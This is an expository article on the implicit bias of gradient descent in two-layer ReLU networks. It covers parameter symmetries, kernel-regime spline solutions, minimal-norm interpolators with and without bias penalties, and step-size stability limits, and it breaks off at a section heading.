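# The implicit bias of gradient descent in function space: how the geometry of the training data shapes what a network learns

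## How training picks one function among the many that fit

A neural network computes a function that depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Given examples that each pair an input with a label, a training algorithm changes the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. Large networks often have more parameters than there are examples, and then there are usually infinitely many perfect fits. These fits agree at the training inputs but can differ everywhere else, so the output on a new input depends on which one the algorithm reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these fits rather than others, without any explicit penalty on the others. Researchers can study it through the parameters or through properties of the functions themselves, such as how sharply they bend, where their kinks lie, and how large their coefficients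 must be.

### The network and its training

Much of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network, which computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x − b₁) + … + v_K·max(0, w_K·x − b_K) + β.

The input x is a vector of d numbers, and each of the K terms is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A unit outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x = b, its activation boundary, and rises linearly on the other side. The coefficient v scales the unit, and the output bias β shifts the whole sum. The function's graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. When the input is a single number, a kink is a point where the slope changes, called a knot. The network has (d + 2)K + 1 parameters, collectively written θ.

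With n examples, the squared loss is L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², which is zero exactly when f fits every label. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), which moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The step size η controls how far θ moves. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update but computes the gradient from one or a few examples picked at random.

As η shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a continuous path, the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The flow is easier to analyse because the theory of differential equations applies to it. Most of the earlier work that *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) builds on approximates gradient descent with the flow, and papers on the discrete steps are rarer. But the approximation can fail. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*,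 Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network with η = 0.01, and gradient descent began to oscillate at around step 2,900. Most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow opens up in that oscillating phase.

### Five points, three fits

An interpolator is a function that fits every label in a dataset exactly. Even a dataset of five inputs on a line, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, has very different interpolators.

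A tent is perhaps the most obvious function that fits. It is zero up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, falls linearly to zero at x = 1, and stays there. Three ReLU units are enough to represent it: max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

A rounded hump also fits: the curve a springy ruler takes when pins hold it at the five points. It dips to about −0.16 between the two outer inputs on each side of the peak. A ReLU network with enough units can follow this curve as closely as one likes in short straight pieces and still pass through all five points, though no finite network can match it exactly.

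Another interpolator is the needle, which is zero except within 0.1 of the middle input, where it rises to a peak of 1. It also needs only three units, with coefficients 10, −20 and 10. Halving its width and doubling the coefficients gives yet another interpolator, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

The tent, the hump and the needle all have zero training loss, so the loss cannot be used to choose between them. At x = 0.5 the tent gives 0.5, the hump about 0.61 and the needle 0. The needle is a terrible guess if the labels record something that varies slowly, but it is the best of the three if the single 1 marks a rare, isolated event.

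### One function, many parameter settings

Different parameters can give the same function, so a statement about parameters is not yet a statement about what the network has learned. Reordering the tent's units leaves its function unchanged. So does multiplying one unit's w and b by ten and dividing its v by ten, because max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts K! orderings of K units and one free positive factor per unit, which gives six orderings and three factors for the tent. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the word fibre for the set of all parameter settings that give one function.

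Because of this redundancy, the function can change in fewer independent directions than the network has parameters. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that when the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the maximum number of these directions is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A two-layer network with ten inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,201 parameters and at most 1,101 such directions.

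ReLU networks also have a less obvious redundancy. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, a unit can be flipped to be active on the other side of its boundary if a linear term is added. When all three of the tent's units are flipped, the linear terms cancel, so max(0, −x − 1) − 2·max(0, −x) + max(0, 1 − x) is the same tent. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Petzka and colleagues that a two-layer ReLU network has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling unless two units share a boundary. The claim is too strong as worded there, because the tent has this extra symmetry even though its three boundaries are all different. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the full list. For a dense set of parameters, the only symmetries are reordering and rescaling, and the flipping identity accounts for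 the one extra class that is special to ReLU.

Training can treat members of the same fibre differently. For the tent, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the first unit's output coefficient is 2.8, the mean of the squares of that unit's outputs 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Scaling the unit's w and b up by ten and its output coefficient down by ten leaves the function unchanged but raises this second derivative to 280. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, is then at least 280, whereas for the original tent it is below 15 (whichever slope one assigns to a unit exactly at its knot). Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η. With η = 0.1 that threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the original parameters but not at the rescaled ones. Since stability can differ between parameter settings of the same function,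 Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, count a function as stable if at least one of its parameter settings is.

The parameters also affect where training goes next. A unit with v = 10 and w = 0.1 computes the same function as one with v = 0.1 and w = 10 if the bias is scaled to match. In the first unit, the gradient on w and b is large compared with their size, so the knot moves quickly. In the second, the knot hardly moves and training mostly adjusts v. Two networks that start with the same function can therefore end with different ones. Gegenfurtner and colleagues discuss the general mechanism by which symmetries produce quantities that gradient flow conserves. Rescaling a unit leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and gradient flow conserves v² − |w|² − b² for each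 unit.

Conversely, training can select sharply among parameters with no effect on the function. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) studied networks without biases, trained on Gaussian inputs labelled by a linear function. Two units can represent a linear function in essentially one way. Four or more units can do so in infinitely many ways, even after ignoring reordering and rescaling, and SGD that starts at any of them never moves because every gradient there is zero. Yet they proved that, from a small enough start, SGD turns every unit close to the direction of the linear function or its exact opposite. While the network's output is still near zero, the labels pull each unit towards one of those two directions with a strength that does not depend on where the unit currently points, so the units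 line up before they grow. Which exact representation SGD approaches does not affect predictions, because all of them compute the same function.

### What a network can express and what training reaches

With enough units, two-layer ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The reachable class, the set of functions that training can end at given the data and settings, can be much smaller than the set the networks can express. Nacson and colleagues proved that stable two-layer networks cannot approximate a certain function well at any fixed positive step size, although a stable network with one more layer represents it exactly.

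Three settings recur in the theory. In the kernel regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the mean-field limit, the width goes to infinity while the units still move, and training becomes the motion of a probability distribution over units. In large-step training, the step size η is large enough that the stability threshold 2/η alone rules out some interpolators.

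Some researchers doubt that gradient descent contributes much to generalisation. They argue that most parameter settings that fit the data generalise well anyway, so one could instead draw random weights until a draw fits. Experiments on this "guess and check" procedure have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) resolves the question for matrix factorisation, in which a product of several matrices has to match a few linear measurements of an unknown matrix. As the width grows, guess and check deteriorates until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent still succeeds. Increasing the depth instead improves guess and check until it generalises perfectly. The width theorem requires an antisymmetric activation such as tanh, or no activation, so it does not cover ReLU.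 The results show that gradient descent is necessary for generalisation in some architectures but not others, so its contribution has to be argued case by case.

### Three kinds of result

Theorems about implicit bias differ in how much they pin down.

Linear regression, f(x) = w·x, is the model case for identifying exactly which function training selects. *Implicit Biases* (Montúfar, 2024) gives a short proof from Gunasekar and colleagues (2018). Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so w always differs from its starting value by a combination of those inputs. Only one w of that form fits the data, and it is the fitting w nearest to the starting point. For example, if the only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2, every w whose two entries add up to 2 fits. Gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (1.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, 0). The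 proof's only assumption about the path is that the loss goes to zero. Exact accounts are scarcer for ReLU networks, because the set of examples that influence a unit changes as the unit's boundary moves. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives one for models with one or two units on high-dimensional data.

A necessary condition is weaker, because every function that training can reach meets it, but many that training never reaches may meet it too. The threshold 2/η gives conditions of this kind. If the needle violates the condition at some step size while the tent and the hump satisfy it, gradient descent cannot settle at the needle, but the condition does not determine whether it ends at the tent, the hump or something else. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025)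 studies all networks with sharpness at most 2/η, including ones that do not fit the labels. A guarantee for every network in such a set covers any that training finds there. A badly behaved network in the set proves less, since training might never reach it, so the paper also reports simulations that test whether training reaches functions of that kind.

Other theorems describe a limit that training approaches but never reaches in finite time. When a hyperplane can separate the two classes and the loss is exponential rather than squared, the loss goes to zero only as the weights grow without bound. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector then converges to that of the separator with the widest margin. How close it is after a given number of steps is a separate question about the rate of convergence. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026),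 in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, take three limits in order: infinite width, then infinite training time, then vanishing noise in the updates. Their theorem holds only at the end of that sequence, so it does not directly cover a network of finite width that trains for a finite time.

### What "data geometry" covers

In all these results, the reachable class depends on where the training inputs lie. One relevant feature of their arrangement is dimension, which can mean either the number of coordinates or the number of directions in which the inputs vary. The two can differ widely, since inputs with a thousand coordinates may all lie in one plane.

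Angles between inputs matter because a gradient step that corrects the output at one input can shift the output at others. In a linear model, a step on the example x changes the output at another input x′ in proportion to x·x′. If the inputs are at right angles to each other, this change is zero, so training fits each label without changing the outputs at the other inputs.

Where the inputs are concentrated also matters. In a filled ball, many inputs sit far inside, and any boundary through them leaves plenty of data on both sides, whereas on a sphere every input is at the edge. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) use the term shatterability for how easily units can divide the data into many small groups, and argue that gradient descent tends to memorise data that are easy to divide this way.

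The outputs a unit can produce on the training data depend on how a hyperplane can split the inputs. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar use a formula from Cover (1965) that counts these splits for points in general position. Five points on a line allow 5 splits, including the one with all five points on the same side. The count rises to 11 in the plane, 15 in three dimensions, and 16 in four dimensions, where every split is possible. On the line, a unit that is active at the middle input is also active at both inputs to its right or both to its left, so producing 1 at the middle input and 0 at the others takes several units whose effects cancel at the other inputs. If the five inputs lie on a circle instead, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a single unit can output 1 at that input and 0 at the other four.

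## Points on a line, small steps: smooth curves and straight segments

On a line, whether training favours the rounded hump or the tent depends largely on whether the knots move. If they stay close to their random initial positions, gradient descent with small steps provably brings a wide network near the hump. A network that fits the labels with the smallest possible weights provably computes the tent, but whether gradient descent finds those weights is a harder question with only partial answers.

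### The tangent kernel

For parameters θ close to the random starting values θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is still a bent function of x, but it is linear in θ. Training it is therefore a linear regression in which the vector ∇f(x, θ₀) takes the place of the input.

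Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the parameters of this linearised network move at the rate −(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ, θ₀). The output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ κ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀).

The function κ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x, just as x·x′ does in a linear model.

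As in linear regression, training ends at the θ nearest to θ₀ among those that fit the data, and θ − θ₀ is a linear combination of the n vectors ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀). The final function is therefore the starting function plus a₁κ(x, x₁) + … + aₙκ(x, xₙ), and the labels determine the coefficients as long as the n vectors are linearly independent.

Several parameter changes δ may produce the same change h(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·δ in the function, and the kernel norm of h is the length of the shortest of them. The functions with a finite norm make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Since training ends at the shortest δ that fits the labels, it ends at the interpolator closest to the starting function in the kernel norm.

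A wide network can behave as if it were linear in its parameters, even though it isn't. Suppose K units have input weights of order one and output weights that start at order 1/√K, which is a common scaling. If all the output weights change by about 1/K in a coordinated way, the output changes by order one, although each weight moves very little. So the Taylor expansion stays accurate throughout training.

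The input weights and biases matter even less. The derivative of the network's output with respect to the output weight vⱼ is the unit's output, which is of order one. The derivatives with respect to the input weight wⱼ and bias bⱼ are multiplied by vⱼ, so they are only of order 1/√K. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) proves that, for the linearised network, training all the parameters and training only the output weights give functions that differ by an amount of order 1/K.

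The kernel itself shows the same imbalance. For a single input number, and leaving out a constant from the output bias, it is

κ(x, x′) = Σ max(0, wⱼx − bⱼ)·max(0, wⱼx′ − bⱼ) + (xx′ + 1)·Σ vⱼ²,

where the last sum runs only over units that are active at both x and x′. With the scaling above, the first sum grows in proportion to K and the last one stays of order one. Other scalings keep the two comparable. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out that case too and found that the kernel norm then involves first derivatives as well as second ones. The last sum also has a kink at x = x′, so the fitted curve can have kinks at the training inputs. The smooth curves below therefore belong to the scaling in which the output weights do nearly all the work.

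### Why small weight changes mean little curvature

When only the output weights change, the function changes by h(x) = Σ uⱼ max(0, wⱼx − bⱼ), where uⱼ is the change in the j-th output weight. Of all the changes that fit the data, training finds the one with the smallest Σ uⱼ².

Suppose every |wⱼ| is 1 and the knots have density p, so that a short stretch of length dx around x holds about K·p(x)·dx of them. A unit whose output weight changes by u bends the function by u at its knot, whichever way the unit faces. If the slope has to change by h″(x)·dx over the stretch, the cheapest way under a sum of squares is to share the bending equally, with u = h″(x)/(K·p(x)) for each unit. The stretch then costs h″(x)²·dx/(K·p(x)), and all the stretches together cost

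(1/K) ∫ h″(x)²/p(x) dx.

The penalty for bending is therefore high where knots are scarce. It is also high for abrupt bends. Changing the slope by 1 over a stretch of length ε has a penalty proportional to 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so a corner like the tent's has an infinite penalty.

If the input weights differ in size, units with larger |w| bend the function more for the same change in v. The density p(x) is then replaced by ζ(x), which is p(x) times the average of w² among units with a knot at x. This sketch leaves out any straight-line part of h, which has no curvature but still takes some weight to produce.

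Jin and Montúfar proved the sketched result for gradient descent on all the parameters of the actual network, with small enough steps. The trained function is close to the interpolator g that minimises ∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))²/ζ(x) dx, where f₀ is the function at initialisation and the integral runs over the part of the data's range where ζ is positive. The largest gap between the network and g on that part is of order K^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes four times as many units. They proved the same for stochastic gradient descent.

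The theorem requires first subtracting a suitable straight line ux + v from the labels. The proof shows that such constants u and v exist but gives no practical way to find them. This step is unnecessary for a network with a skip connection, a direct linear path from the input to the output that bypasses the units.

### When the curve is a natural cubic spline

A natural cubic spline is a cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring data points. The pieces join with equal values, slopes and second derivatives, and the second derivative is zero at the two outermost points. The spline has the smallest ∫ (f″)² of all interpolators.

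Training therefore gives this spline if the starting function is zero, ζ is constant across the data, and the straight-line adjustment or a skip connection is used. The starting function is zero if the initial units come in pairs that cancel. Jin and Montúfar computed ζ for common initialisations. It is constant if w is −1 or 1 and b is uniform on an interval that covers the data, and also if w and b are independent and uniform with a wide enough range for b. Gaussian weights and biases with equal variance make ζ proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Curvature is then penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the learned function bends mostly near x = 0.

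For the five points with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the natural cubic spline is the rounded hump. Its second derivative is 0 at x = −2, rises to 18/7 at −1, falls to −30/7 at 0, and is symmetric about x = 0. On the leftmost interval, with t = x + 2, the spline is (3/7)(t³ − t), which is negative between the two inputs and reaches its lowest value, −0.165, at x ≈ −1.42. The curve dips because it has to be climbing by the time it passes through x = −1, and starting to turn before that point keeps the integral of its squared second derivative smaller.

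Several papers described the kernel regime as cubic spline interpolation without the straight-line condition. Besides Williams and colleagues, they include Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, who trained only the output weights, and *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020). Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, pointed out the omission and derived the exact cost for a plain ReLU network with no adjustment of the labels. With input weights of length one, the change h in the function minimises the weighted curvature integral plus two terms that depend on slopes:

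- (h′(+∞) + h′(−∞))², which favours opposite slopes at the two ends;
- a multiple of (B(h′(+∞) − h′(−∞)) − (h(B) + h(−B)))², when the initial biases lie between −B and B. It favours a U shape if h is above zero at the ends and an upside-down U if it is below.

These terms visibly change the curve through the five points. With input weights of ±1, biases uniform on [−2, 2] and a network that starts at zero, minimising the exact cost gives end slopes of ±0.3, compared with ±0.43 for the spline, and the dip shrinks from −0.165 to −0.148. Adding 10 to every label leaves the shape of the cubic spline unchanged, but the plain network's end slopes become ±1.8 and its curve sags 0.38 below the outer labels. The network reproduces the spline exactly only if the constant added to the labels is 6/7. Liang and Montúfar observed the same sensitivity to vertical shifts in experiments with 4,860 units.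 Training on five shifted copies of one dataset gave clearly different shapes, and the natural cubic spline appeared only for very specific labels.

Their paper also helps to explain where the square in (h″)² comes from. Mirror flow is a family of training rules that measure the size of a parameter change with a convex function instead of squared length. For a broad class of these functions, an infinitely wide network reaches the same solution as under gradient flow, because each weight changes so little that any smooth measure of the change is approximately quadratic. If the measure grows more sensitive as the width increases, this approximation fails. For units that compute an absolute value, Liang and Montúfar proved that the penalty on curvature then takes other forms, although the weights still barely move. The preference for evenly spread bending therefore depends on how gradient descent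 measures parameter changes, as well as on the knots staying in place.

Training that stops early has a spline description too. After t steps with step size η/K, the function approximately minimises

Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (1/(ηt)) ∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))²/ζ(x) dx.

When ζ is constant and the network starts as the zero function, this is a smoothing spline, a standard statistical tool for fitting noisy data. Its penalty on curvature weakens as training goes on. Heiss and colleagues derived a similar correspondence for networks in which only the output weights train. Jin and Montúfar combined their own formula with a 1983 result on smoothing splines to show that, for n evenly spaced inputs with noisy labels and a target with two continuous derivatives, stopping after a number of steps proportional to n^(4/5) gives a mean squared error of order n^(−4/5).

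### The smallest weights

The calculation changes when the knots can move. Suppose a network has as many units as it needs, and we want to represent a function f with the smallest possible ½ Σ (vⱼ² + wⱼ²), leaving out the biases. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises squared weights, pushes this sum down. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) found the minimum sum for every function of one variable.

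Their derivation uses the fact that a unit can be rescaled without changing the function. Since ½(v² + w²) ≥ |v||w|, with equality when |v| = |w|, rescaling can reduce a unit's ½(v² + w²) to |v||w|, which is the size of the slope change at its knot. Summed over a network with balanced units, ½(v² + w²) therefore equals the sum of the absolute slope changes. Units that bend the function in opposite directions at the same place increase this sum unnecessarily, so the smallest sum that produces the bending in f is ∫ |f″(x)| dx. At a corner, where f″ does not exist in the ordinary sense, the integral counts the jump in slope.

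The straight-line part adds a second requirement. A unit that is active on the right contributes a slope at +∞ and none at −∞, and a unit that is active on the left does the opposite. Either way, the unit adds at most |v||w| to |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, so the cost can never be lower than that quantity. Savarese and colleagues proved that the cost is exactly the larger of the two:

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

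The function f(x) = x shows why the extra term is necessary. It has no curvature, but representing it takes two ReLU units, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and its cost is 2.

The kernel regime penalizes sharp changes in slope differently. Its knots are fixed, and a slope change of 1 has a smaller penalty the more units share it. When the knots are free, the penalty is 1 whether one unit makes the whole change or ten units each make a tenth of it, so a corner is penalized no more than a gradual bend with the same total change in slope. The table compares the three interpolators of the five points under both penalties, with constant knot density for the kernel regime. Its last column gives the penalty when the biases are also counted.

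| Interpolator | ∫ (f″)² | ∫ \|f″\| | ∫ √(1 + x²)·\|f″\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | infinite | 4 | 4.8 |
| Rounded hump | 13.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Needle | infinite | 40 | 40.1 |

The tent's slope goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0, for a total change of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. No interpolator can have a smaller total. The average slope between neighbouring inputs has to be 0, 1, −1 and 0 in turn, so the slope must take each of these values at some point, and moving between them requires a total change of at least 4. The hump's total is larger because it first slopes downwards and later climbs more steeply than the tent. The tent stays at zero between −2 and −1, where the hump dips.

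The same argument works for any finite dataset on a line. Joining neighbouring points with straight segments gives a minimiser, provided the slopes beyond the first and last points are right. The result also holds at finite width, since a network with slightly more units than examples can reach the minimum.

### Ties, and what penalising the biases changes

On the five points, the tent is the only minimiser. The slope has to rise, fall and rise again, and any overshoot or early turn would add to the total. In general, though, other functions reach the same minimum as straight segments.

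For example, suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have labels 0, 0, 1 and 3. The straight segments joining these points have slopes 0, 1 and 2, with kinks at x = 1 and x = 2. The function max(0, 2x − 3) also fits all four labels, with a single kink at x = 1.5. Both functions have a total slope change of 2, as does any smooth curve through the points whose slope goes from 0 to 2 without ever decreasing. Such ties arise where the data bend in the same direction at two or more consecutive inputs.

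Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, one with 20 units and one with 100, on the same ten points with a weak penalty on the squared weights. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions, because over some stretches the slope can change gradually or abruptly without increasing the cost.

Including the biases in the norm penalty breaks the ties. Each unit then adds at least |v|·√(w² + b²) to the penalty, which equals its slope change multiplied by √(1 + x²), since its knot lies at x = b/w. For networks with a free skip connection, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that the total penalty is ∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx, and that exactly one interpolator minimises it for any dataset. In the four-point example, the penalty is 2·√3.25 ≈ 3.61 for the single kink and √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the two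 kinks, so the single kink is preferred. Because √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, merging two kinks of the same sign at their weighted average position always lowers the penalty. For the five points, the tent remains the unique minimiser because its kinks alternate in sign and cannot be merged.

The minimiser often has as few kinks as any interpolator can have. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for data in which no six consecutive points bend in the same direction throughout, and gave a counterexample for data that break this condition. Six consecutive points on a quadratic function are enough to break it. In their experiment with 200 units, penalising all the parameters led to a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When they left the biases out of the penalty, the kinks were scattered and the function was nearly smooth in places.

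Penalising the biases also makes the solution depend on how far the inputs are from the origin. If the biases are not penalised, shifting all the inputs along the line shifts the solution by the same amount. When they are, the advantage of merging kinks is greatest near zero and shrinks further out. If the four inputs above move ten units to the right, the single kink's advantage drops from 0.045 to about 0.00016. In theory the single kink still has the lower penalty, but the difference is too small to reliably affect a training run with any noise or a finite stopping time. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) extended the penalty that leaves out the biases to inputs with several coordinates, where ∫ |f″| becomes a norm that is harder to picture.

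### What the data control

In the kernel regime, the architecture and the initialisation fix the space of available functions and the penalty on each one, independently of the data. They do this by determining the kernel κ, and so the positions of the knots and the weight 1/ζ on curvature. The data only constrain the function's values at the n training inputs. Even a network with millions of parameters therefore learns a function from a family of dimension about n, with one adjustable term κ(x, xᵢ) per training input.

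The final function therefore does not depend on how often each input occurs. Listing one example a hundred times, or giving it a hundred times the weight in the loss, changes the speed of training but not the closest interpolator, because the function must still satisfy the same conditions.

Input density affects which parts of the function the network learns first. Under the linearised dynamics, the errors on the training set split into components that each shrink exponentially, at rates given by the eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix of kernel values. Slowly varying components usually have the largest eigenvalues, so training fits broad trends before fine detail, an effect known as frequency bias. Having more examples in a region speeds up learning there. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) illustrates this with data that are dense on one side and sparse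 on the other. The network took 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency part on the sparse side, and by then it had already fitted most of the high-frequency part on the dense side.

A network stopped at that point would capture detail where data are plentiful and only a rough shape elsewhere. The smoothing-spline formula suggests the same, since a dense region contributes more terms to the sum of squared errors while the penalty on curvature stays the same. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) uses the tangent kernel to analyse frequency bias for arbitrary non-uniform data, and shows that a different loss can strengthen, weaken or even reverse it. In the kernel regime, such a loss changes the path training takes but not the interpolator it converges to.

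With the smallest weights, the data have more influence. The penalty ∫ |f″| is also fixed in advance, but the inputs and labels determine how many knots the function needs and where they go. For the five points, the kernel solution bends over the whole interval from −2 to 2, while the tent bends only at the three middle inputs. When the fit is exact, density again has no effect on the solution, because repeating an example does not add a new condition.

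### From smallest weights to gradient flow

The spline theorems describe the function that a training algorithm converges to. The theorems of Savarese and colleagues and of Boursier and Flammarion describe the fit with the smallest weights, whether or not any algorithm finds it. An explicit penalty on the weights pushes training towards that fit, although training could still get stuck elsewhere. Without a penalty, we need a separate argument that training tends towards small weights.

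The motion of the knots gives some support to the idea. Williams and colleagues showed that a network stays in the kernel regime if the conserved quantity v² − w² − b² is strongly negative for every unit, and that the knots move if it is strongly positive. In the mean-field limit, they found that a training input attracts knots when its error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the errors around it. When they fitted a sine wave, raising the conserved quantity turned a smooth fit into one with clusters of knots at the training inputs. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* likewise attributes all behaviour outside the kernel regime to moving knots. Neither result identifies the final function, so neither proves that training ends at the minimiser of ∫ |f″|.

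For the squared loss, gradient flow does not always end at the interpolator with the smallest weight norm. Boursier and Flammarion cite counterexamples from papers of 2021 and 2023. In some of these, gradient flow favours the fit with the fewest kinks instead. The two fits often coincide when the data lie on a line, which may be why researchers had conjectured that training minimises the norm.

Classification with an exponential or logistic loss is better understood. The labels are −1 or 1, and the weights grow without bound, as they do for a linear classifier. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that once gradient flow classifies the data well enough, the direction of the parameter vector converges to that of a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest weights, biases included, for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every example. A KKT point satisfies first-order conditions for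 a minimum, but it need not be a global or even a local minimum.

Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, showed that KKT points are still simple functions. If the true labels switch sign at most r times along the line, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 straight pieces, however many units it has. This bound holds for any initialisation, provided the loss falls below 1/n at some point. To guarantee this, they started with unusually large hidden weights, which keep the knots nearly fixed until every example is classified correctly. The width they require depends on how close together the switches are, not on the number of examples. They also proved that some excess width is necessary, because for one target function, networks with fewer than about 1.3r units fail.

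In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) characterised all the minimisers for data with at least three label switches and a mild condition on where zero lies among them. Every minimiser takes the values −1 and 1 exactly at the two inputs on either side of each switch. Its kinks all lie inside the stretches of equal labels between switches, and bend upwards where the label is −1 and downwards where it is 1. If the biases are not penalised, the kinks within a stretch can usually vary in number and position, so there are infinitely many minimisers. If the biases are penalised, each of these stretches has exactly one kink and the minimiser is unique, with r straight pieces, far fewer than the bound of 32r + 67. Boursier and Flammarion had conjectured this uniqueness.

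One of their examples has inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1, so r = 3. The unique minimiser joins the four points with three segments, where the earlier bound allows up to 163. Its total slope change is 6. But the problem without a bias penalty also has KKT points with objective values of 7 and 11, whose functions have unnecessary kinks near the ends. Drabik and colleagues constructed similar examples with penalised biases. Convergence to a KKT point therefore does not prove that gradient flow reaches the minimiser.

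Drabik and colleagues proved that a free skip connection removes these inferior points, making every KKT point a global minimiser at any width for which one exists. But the convergence theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky do not cover such networks. They require that scaling all the parameters by a constant scales the output by a fixed power of that constant, which is not true with a skip connection. Gradient flow has therefore been proved to reach a KKT point only in the plain network, where that point has not been proved optimal.

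Explicit weight decay narrows the choice further, even without a penalty on the biases. When the decay is weak enough, any minimiser of the penalised logistic loss has all its kinks in a single gap between two neighbouring inputs. Most of the infinitely many smallest-weight classifiers don't have this property, so they can't be the limit of these minimisers as the decay goes to zero. When several functions minimise the limiting objective equally well, the one a network ends at can therefore depend on how the problem approaches that limit.

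## Points on a line, large steps: smoother near the centre of the data

With small steps, the initialisation and the movement of the knots determine whether training ends near the hump or near the tent. For inputs on a line, large steps also limit how much the learned function can bend, whatever the initialisation, because gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The limit is tightest in the middle of the data and disappears at the ends.

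### Where the limit 2/η comes from

Let θ* be a minimum of the training loss and H the Hessian there. Close to θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), so one step of gradient descent gives

θₜ₊₁ − θ* ≈ (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ*).

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from θ* by 1 − ηλ. If λ is between 0 and 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1 and the distance does not grow. If λ is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic function whose Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1. The largest stable step size is 2/20 = 0.1. With η = 0.09, the factor in the steep direction is −0.8 and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and gradient descent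 diverges in that direction, although it still converges in the shallow one.

A minimum is linearly stable if the approximate update above, started within a small distance of it, eventually stays within that distance. For gradient descent on the full dataset, this holds exactly when the sharpness is at most 2/η. The same condition is necessary for SGD, because its steps follow gradient descent on average. It is not sufficient, because the noise can push training out of a minimum where gradient descent would have stayed.

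### Training near the limit

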